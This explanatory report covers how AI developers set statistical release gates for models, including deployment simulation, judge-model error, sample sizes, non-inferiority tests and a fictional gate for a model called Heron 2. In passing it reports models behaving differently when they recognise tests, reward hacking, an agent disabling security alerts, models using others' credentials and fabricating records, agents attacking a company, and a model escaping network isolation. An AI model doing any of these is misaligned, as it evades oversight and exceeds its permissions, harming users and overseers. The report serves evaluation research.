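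Tasks that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to outside systems, and a developer can't let an untested model act on them. The researchers therefore had a second language model imitate the systems' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. Another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

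Rates also change after release. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A release criterion that limits a rate therefore has to state the period over which the developer will measure it.

Suppose a developer tolerates at most 20 flagged replies per 100,000 in each harmful-content category and for calculator hacking. GPT-5.4 would pass on emotional reliance with a forecast of 10.6, then exceed the limit in deployment at 32.1. The developer could allow for error by requiring forecasts to be at most a quarter of the limit, or 5 per 100,000. This fourfold allowance would have covered the underestimates in 19 of the 20 categories, including emotional reliance, but not calculator hacking, where the forecast of 1.7 would still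 pass. The stricter rule would also fail some categories that stayed within the limit, such as graphic violence, which was forecast at 11.5 and measured at 13.7.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested less than the forecasts. Applied in retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but this is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new types of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new type occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit catches every type that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

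### The same judge before and after release

A judge model labels the replies in both the pre-release forecast and the post-release check, so its errors affect both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge model flags 10 of these along with 10 harmless ones. The measured rate is 20 per 100,000 both before and after release, so the forecast looks perfect despite the judge model's errors.

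Suppose a model misbehaves 40 times per 100,000 responses, in subtle ways that the judge model catches only a quarter of the time. If the same judge model grades both the pre-release simulation and deployed use, the forecast and the observed rate will both be about 10 per 100,000. A close match between them therefore shows that the simulation reproduced real use, but it doesn't test the judge model.

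Williams and colleagues used judge instructions that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports. For the misalignment categories, the judge model also read the candidate's reasoning before its reply. It counts a fabricated fact, for example, only if that reasoning indicates that the candidate knew the fact was untrue. If later models reason less openly, the measured rate could fall even if they deceive users just as often. A developer can guard against this by having people label both flagged and unflagged replies from each new model.

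### A rate instead of an average score

Even with these errors, the rate of a specific misbehaviour is a better release criterion for safety than an average preference score. A rate of zero means the misbehaviour did not occur, and the unit stays the same when the developer retrains a reward model. People can also debate whether 30 cases of encouraged dependence per 100,000 replies are tolerable, which they can't do with an average reward of 2.1.

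Bad replies involving emotional reliance rose by 19.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If a reward model had scored each of these additional replies five points lower, the average reward would have fallen by only about 0.001. The rise can be seen by counting such replies, even if the model's tone improves elsewhere.

A rate covers only the misbehaviour that someone has defined, and mild and severe cases count equally. It also gives little information about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. They see their method as a supplement to adversarial tests for such cases.

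### When a model recognises the test

A test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

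A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will check its work. This occurred in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests (tests for deception, cheating and similar conduct) but in 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure of test awareness, the rate in simulated conversations was within 2.6 times the rate in real ones. Basing tests on real conversations thus removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, although simulated tools can bring some back.

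It is harder to predict how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports a study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped in choosing between models. But they were a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, so they could not reliably show whether a model met a limit on that rate.

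Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

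According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The quality of those evals therefore limits the strength of the claim.

One of Anthropic's objections is that a test that rewards refusals would favour a model that declines every question about suicide, even though that model would fail a person in crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Meta's tests of Llama 2 with harmless but alarming prompts had already shown why the second measure is necessary. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) applies the same principle to a public safety index, which combines four existing tests with a new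 test of whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. Such an index can compare models, but results on selected prompts don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

Anthropic's other main objection is to single-prompt tests, since people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. In Anthropic's example, described by Business Standard, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

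A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on whether the developer counts replies or conversations. If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each reply, independently of the others, it fails in 4.9% of five-reply conversations. The figure would probably be higher if users persistently escalated. This model would meet a release limit of 2% failures if the developer counted replies, but not if the developer counted conversations.

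Deployment simulation only partly answers this objection. It often starts in the middle of a long conversation, but the previous model wrote all the earlier replies. If the candidate would have conceded a little more at each turn, the simulation misses the cumulative effect. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and used ordinary traffic, where deliberate escalation is presumably rare.

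Anthropic warns that a judge model may pass a harmful reply because the reply includes a warning. It recommends checking such verdicts against those of human experts.

### What decides a release in late 2026

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The evidence includes automated tests and, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests measure the right things.

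After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its reviews to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out different protections for each stage:

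- during research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments;
- when staff begin to use a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely;
- when the public gets access, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

OpenAI acknowledges that the added requirements slow releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post.

In its post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes three sources of evidence. The first is fixed tests for known failures, such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users. The company also monitors models during training and in real work, where it can find failures that no test covers. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. Finally, AI auditors repeatedly change a task in response to what the model does, to find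 failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for in normal use. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into new fixed tests, and says its decisions on training and deployment draw on much more than fixed-test scores.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet, IT之家 reports. If a developer withholds a model altogether because of its test results, there is no public use to compare with the tests, so nobody can find out whether it was wrongly blocked. Developers can check forecasts only for the models they release, which are usually the ones whose forecasts looked acceptable.

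Outsiders have limited means to check either kind of decision. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations closer access. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the access too narrow, partly because most of the assessors can't talk freely to staff.

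Outside groups can also run deployment simulations using public data. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, and correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases. An outside group could use this method to notice a large discrepancy in a developer's claims, but it is hardly accurate enough to certify a model.

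Developers' rules also leave room for judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that its Mythos 5.2 model did not cross the company's second threshold for biological risk, but objects that it is unclear what higher result would have. Without a stated cutoff, the threshold isn't a strict release criterion.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses a reward-model score as a safety criterion for release. OpenAI and Anthropic describe capability thresholds, tests for particular failures, monitoring and expert review. Meta came closest with Llama 2, using reward-model scores to choose between versions, but it withheld the 34-billion-parameter model for lack of red-teaming. Developers may use such scores privately, and many published misbehaviour rates already rely on judge models. But these models classify replies as containing a named fault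 or not, and the developer can check each classification against a human reading of the same reply.

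## How large a measured gain justifies a threshold

Suppose a candidate wins 53% of its comparisons with the current model, and the release gate requires more than 50%. Chance may have produced the extra 3 points. If the gain is real, it may still be too small to justify replacing a model that works. Even a large, real gain may come from a friendlier tone, even though the gate is meant to block models that give harmful replies. A developer can use statistics to estimate how likely chance is to produce such a gain, but statistics helps much less in deciding how large a gain matters, and hardly at all in deciding whether the test measures the right thing.

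### The noise in a comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of prompts. If the scores on n prompts have variance Var(s), the average score has a standard error of

SE = sqrt(Var(s) / n).

In about 95% of such tests, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

When two models answer the same prompts, the developer should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and work with the differences, d:

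SE_paired = sqrt(Var(d) / n).

Hard prompts tend to lower both models' scores, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt cancels this shared variation. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the measured gain compared with testing the models on separate sets of prompts.

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Tests often break this assumption by including several questions about one passage, several translations of one question or several turns of one conversation. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For each cluster c, add up how far its differences lie from the overall average difference, and call the total D_c. Then

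SE_paired,clustered = sqrt(sum of D_c² over all clusters) / n.

If the differences within a cluster all have the same sign, D_c is large and the standard error grows. Miller computed the clustered and ordinary standard errors of an Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44, so the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

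To plan a test, the developer needs the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test will find with a stated probability. The usual choices are 5% significance, meaning that the test declares a difference between two equal models 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that it finds a true difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. For a difference δ, Miller's formula gives

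n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies across repeated answers to the same prompt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of replies per prompt. At 5% significance and 80% power, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, which squares to 7.85.

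If ω² = 1/9 and repeated answers to the same question don't vary, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires 969 questions. Miller gets 1/9 by assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's formula gives 1/12 under those assumptions, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. Either way, a test of a few hundred questions is too small to reliably detect a 3-point gain.

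Drawing more replies to each prompt makes smaller gains detectable if the answers vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's sampling temperature, which makes its replies less random, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. A lower temperature is also a poor fit for a release gate because users will get the model at its normal temperature.

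The same formula works for reward-model scores. If the paired differences between two models have a standard deviation of 2 reward points, detecting an average gain of 0.1 takes 7.85 × 4 / 0.01, or 3,140 prompts.

### Win rates without ties

When people must choose one of two replies and the models are equally good, each comparison is like a coin toss, with a variance of 1/4. The number of comparisons needed to detect a gain g over 50% is therefore

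n = 7.85 × (1/4) / g² = 1.96 / g².

(This 1.96 is a quarter of 7.85. It matches the number of standard errors in a 95% interval only by coincidence.)

| Comparisons | Win rate needed to pass | True win rate that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| 584 | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| 784 | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| 4,900 | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| 19,600 | 50.7% | 51.0% |

The second row uses the number of helpfulness prompts on which Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT using automatic judges. A set of that size can reliably detect gains of about 5.8 points or more. It was large enough to detect Llama 2's lead of more than 10 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but it would miss many gains smaller than 5.8 points.

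A small test also exaggerates the gains it detects. If the true win rate is 52%, a candidate passes a test with 584 comparisons about one time in six, and only when chance raises the measured gain from 2 points to 4 or more. A developer who then announces the measured gain is reporting at least twice the true gain.

A win-rate threshold has to specify how ties are counted. In Meta's human comparison on about 4,000 prompts, Llama 2's win rate against ChatGPT is 51.75% if each tie counts as half a win and 52.6% if ties are left out. Either way, the result is about 2.7 standard errors above chance if the prompts are independent. But if the threshold were 52%, the model would fail by the first method and pass by the second.

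### The tested prompts and the next ones

A developer may want to know how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, or how well it would do on others like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency, as AI 800-3.

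Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy usually have nearly the same value but different margins of error. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, spread evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. If the model answers each question once, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 1.6 for generalised accuracy. If it answers each question ten times, the standard errors fall to 0.4 and 1.0. More answers can reduce the error in benchmark accuracy almost to zero, but they can't reduce the error in generalised accuracy below 0.9, because a different 1,000 questions might have been easier or harder.

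Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A release gate nearly always needs the generalised figure, because users will write prompts that the test doesn't contain. A developer who reports the narrower interval, for benchmark accuracy, may pass a candidate that does better only on the benchmark's own questions.

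Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. None of these intervals accounts for error from a poor choice of questions. If staff wrote the prompts to resemble an exam, the result generalises to other exam-style questions. Deployment simulation instead samples prompts from actual use.

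### Errors by the judge

So far, the win rate has come from people. For a judge model or reward model that agrees with people in a share a of comparisons, whichever model they prefer, the earlier formula for the reported win rate simplifies to

measured gain = (2a − 1) × true gain.

An accuracy of 75% halves the measured gain, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that gain, so the developer needs four times as many. Detecting a true win rate of 55% then takes 3,136 comparisons instead of 784, and at 65% accuracy it takes about 8,700. To estimate the human win rate, the developer can divide the measured gain by 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy, but must divide its standard error by the same number, so the correction doesn't make the result more certain.

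The judge's accuracy, a, is an estimate. If the judge agreed with people's choices in 75% of 200 comparisons, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 69% to 81%. A measured gain of 2.5 points then corresponds to a true gain of between 4.0 and 6.6 points, before allowing for noise in the measured gain.

Errors that favour one model need a different correction. Suppose people are evenly split between two models, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time when they prefer the candidate but only 70% of the time when they prefer the current model. Its overall accuracy is still 75%, as before, but it gives the candidate a win rate of 55%. Although the candidate is no better than the current model, it passes about 80% of the time with 784 verdicts and almost always with 4,900.

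If the developer knows both agreement rates, s for comparisons in which people prefer the candidate and t for the others, the human win rate w follows from the judge's win rate p:

w = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

In the example, (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) gives back 50%. The developer has to measure s and t with human labels on the replies of the two models under test.

An automatic judge can replace only some of the human votes needed to compare two models. Evaluators can collect human votes on a random subset of prompts, then use the judge's verdicts on all prompts to correct for a subset that happens to favour one model. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, this reduces the number of human votes needed by a share of about (2a − 1)², where a is the judge's accuracy. The reduction is a quarter at 75% accuracy and nearly two-thirds at 90%. A mediocre judge is therefore useful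 for screening many candidates but saves few human votes in the final comparison.

*Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends validating automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Sample size also matters. For their set of medical tests, MedHELM, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used three language models as a jury to grade free-text answers. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 among clinicians. They conclude that the jury mirrors clinicians' judgement well enough to stand in for them. But they had clinicians' ratings for only 56 cases, and the 95% interval for the jury's agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury could agree with clinicians much less or much more than clinicians agree with each other.

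### Another run of the same recipe

In the 20-variant DPO experiment described earlier, plain DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across five runs that differed only in random seed. Adding test prompts does not reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

A developer who releases one particular checkpoint can ignore variation between training runs, since users will get only that checkpoint. But one good run isn't enough to show that a new reward model or loss function is better and should be used for future releases. It also isn't enough if staff test one run and deploy another.

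*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, trains each version with five seeds and puts a 95% interval of 2.776 standard errors on either side of the average difference. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. For example, if a new recipe beats the old one by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points across five seeds, the average gain is 3 points with a standard error of 0.71, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0. The study uses the lower end of the interval to decide its non-inferiority tests, so a good average alone isn't enough to pass one.

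### The best of twenty candidates

A developer who trains and tests 20 candidates will want to release the one with the highest score. Suppose all 20 are exactly as good as the current model, and each is tested on its own 784 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 20 independent normal errors is on average about 1.9 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring candidate will typically show a win rate of 53.3%. Each candidate has a 2.5% chance of reaching the passing mark of 53.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 reaches it is 40%.

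If the candidates answer the same prompts and are compared with the same replies from the current model, they share some of their errors, so the inflation is smaller. But it doesn't disappear, and the developer can't easily calculate it. As with private arena variants, the developer can correct for it by retesting the winner on new comparisons. That test has a single candidate, so the chance of a false pass returns to 2.5%. The people who train the model must not have seen the new prompts. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that keeps test data sequestered for this purpose, at first for models that handle images as well as text, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

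When fresh data are too expensive, a stricter significance threshold can compensate for the number of comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one less, and so on. If a result is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this correction to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models, using their published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, which would have passed the usual 5% test on its own. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores, so he could not pair their answers question by question. A paired test might confirm some of the three gaps.

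Repeatedly checking one candidate also makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer looks at the results after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, the chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Developers should therefore specify in advance, as part of the gate, when they will analyse the results.

### How much is enough

With 100,000 comparisons, a win rate of 50.5% is clearly above chance, but few users would notice the difference. The developer still has to decide how large a gain is worth having.

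There appears to be no published general rule for how large a measured gain justifies a threshold, although one may exist in a less obvious source. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft to public comment until 31 March. No final version seems to have followed, and the International Network's July 2026 document still refers readers to the draft. The Network's document recommends checking whether a test has enough questions to detect the differences of interest, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

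Individual studies set their own margins, for different reasons:

- *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a margin of 2 points of accuracy before seeing the data, noting that its paired comparisons could not establish a smaller one. It advises a smaller margin for anyone to whom a wrong action costs much more than a review.
- *Lost at C* (2022), which tested whether programmers write less secure code with an AI assistant, tolerated up to 10% more vulnerabilities per line. It says that organisations facing different threats may choose differently.
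- *Self-Verifier Capture* uses a formula. Its margin is half the improvement that an established method achieves, or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger.

One weakness of the last formula as a model for release gates is that a noisier test gives a looser margin, which makes the gate less safe. Suppose the established method improves the score by 1 point and the standard error is 0.8. The margin is then 1.6 points, so a new version could lose the whole improvement and still fall within the margin. The developer should first decide what loss is tolerable, then make the test large enough to detect it.

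One way to judge the size of a difference is to convert percentages into numbers of events. If users receive a million replies a week on sensitive subjects, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows 2,000 more harmful replies a week. For helpfulness, the smallest useful gain depends on how much disruption switching causes, such as retesting products built on the old model and annoying users who liked it.

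To be confident that a candidate's true win rate exceeds a minimum of, say, 52%, the developer must require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 52%. If the developer instead passes any candidate whose measured win rate is 52% or more, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 52% passes half the time, and a somewhat worse one passes nearly as often. The number of comparisons needed depends on how far the candidate's true win rate is above the minimum. If the true rate is 55%, which is 3 points above, the test needs 1.96 / 0.03², or about 2,180 comparisons. If it is 53%, the test needs 19,600.

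### Showing that a model is no less safe

Safety gates are usually meant to check whether a candidate is worse than the current model. Passing a candidate whenever a test finds no significant increase in harm rewards weak testing, because a test with ten prompts will hardly ever find one.

In a non-inferiority test, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it, the evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the candidate is worse by at least the margin Δ. The candidate passes only if the data are inconsistent with that hypothesis, which means that the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

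*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares two release rules in an example where the candidate is truly worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. On the same data, a gate that passes every candidate without detected harm releases this one 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority gate releases it 0.08% of the time.

To plan such a test, suppose the current model gives harmful replies to 1% of the test prompts, the margin is 0.2 points, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin. A candidate as safe as the current model should pass 80% of the time. The error now matters in only one direction, so 1.645 replaces 1.96:

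n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 30,600 replies per model.

Halving the margin quadruples n, the number of replies needed. If the margin stays a fixed fraction of the current model's harm rate, it takes more replies to show that a new model is no worse when the models are safer. With a harm rate of 0.1% and a margin that is again a fifth of it, n rises to about 309,000.

A judge model's errors further increase the number of replies needed. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. A true rise of 0.2 percentage points in the rate of harmful replies then shows up as 0.16 points, among many false alarms, and the test needs about 62,500 replies per model. Having people read each flagged reply removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the harmful replies the judge missed.

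When a gate tests many kinds of harm separately, reducing the risk of blocking a safe model can increase the risk of releasing a harmful one. If a candidate must pass 20 non-inferiority tests, each with 80% power and independent random error, a candidate as safe as the current model passes all of them about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 2.5 times as many replies per test. *Certifying Model Upgrades* warns that relaxing each test by the usual correction for multiple comparisons makes a bad release more likely under the rule that looks for detected harm. Correcting for 20 tests would raise the pass rate of the candidate in its example from 56% to about 90%.

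Comparing every candidate with the same reference model, instead of with its predecessor, keeps tolerated losses from adding up over successive releases.

### When no failure appears

Some failures are so serious that the developer will accept none in the test, but a test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n replies is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 replies, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 replies without a failure.

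The rule assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit for 3,000 replies doubles to 0.2%. The same rule applies to checks for missed failures. If people read 2,000 replies that the judge passed and find nothing wrong, the judge could still be missing harm in as many as 0.15% of the replies it passes, which is three-quarters of the 0.2-point margin used above.

Rare failures barely change an average score. If 1 reply in 1,000 scores 10 points lower, the average falls by 0.01 points. If the paired differences between the models otherwise have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting that shift takes more than 78,000 prompts. But a sample of 3,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one of these failures, which a person reading the reply could recognize without a statistical test.

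*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, similarly objects to reporting only means and standard errors, because they can hide how severe the failures are. It recommends also reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity, since a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly.

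### A gate for a fictional candidate

A developer wants to replace its assistant, Heron 1, with Heron 2. It trained 20 checkpoints and chose the one with the highest reward-model win rate, 57%. Because the developer used that win rate to select the candidate, it doesn't use it to decide whether to release the model. Before testing, the developer writes down four requirements and collects new prompts for each.

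1. **Helpfulness.** People compare the two models' replies to 2,200 ordinary user prompts, with one comparison per prompt and no ties. The lower end of the 95% interval for Heron 2's win rate must be above 52%.
2. **Agreement with mistaken users.** Each model answers 3,300 prompts in which the user states something false. Heron 1 is known to agree about 12% of the time. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval for any increase must be below 2 points.
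3. **Harmful replies.** Each model answers 31,000 prompts on sensitive subjects. A judge model screens the replies and people confirm every one it flags. The upper end of the interval for any increase must be below 0.2 points.
4. **Severe failures.** Specialists hold 6,000 conversations with Heron 2 designed to extract dangerous help. There must be no severe failure, which would put the rate at or below 0.05%.

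The second requirement exists because people may prefer a model that flatters them, so a good result on the first could be a warning sign. The tests could also block a good model. Each of the first three has about 80% power, so a candidate as good as hoped passes all three only about half the time if chance affects them independently. The fourth is stricter still. A model that fails severely once in 20,000 conversations, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a 26% chance of at least one severe failure in 6,000 conversations. The developer accepts these odds because Heron 1 works well and a delay would do little harm.

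| Requirement | Heron 1 | Heron 2 | 95% limit | Must be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | 1,210 wins of 2,200 (55.0%) | At least 52.9% | Above 52% | Pass |
| Agreement with mistaken users | 396 of 3,300 (12.0%) | 406 of 3,300 (12.3%) | Rise of at most 1.6 points | Below 2 points | Pass |
| Harmful replies | 310 of 31,000 (1.00%) | 341 of 31,000 (1.10%) | Rise of at most 0.23 points | Below 0.2 points | Fail |
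| Severe failures | – | 0 of 6,000 | At most 0.05% | At most 0.05% | Pass |

Heron 2 is blocked because the test was required to rule out a 0.2-point increase in harmful replies and did not. The measured increase is not statistically significant, at only 1.2 standard errors above zero, but that does not meet the requirement. The developer cannot keep adding prompts to narrow the interval, because the plan allowed only one analysis.

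Staff instead read the harmful replies. Heron 2 gave 40 about doses of medicine and Heron 1 gave 9, while each gave 301 on all other subjects. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though searching results for a pattern often turns up a coincidence. The developer finds that a batch of new training examples rewarded confident answers about dosage, removes the batch and trains again. The retrained model counts as new, so it has to meet all four requirements on new prompts.
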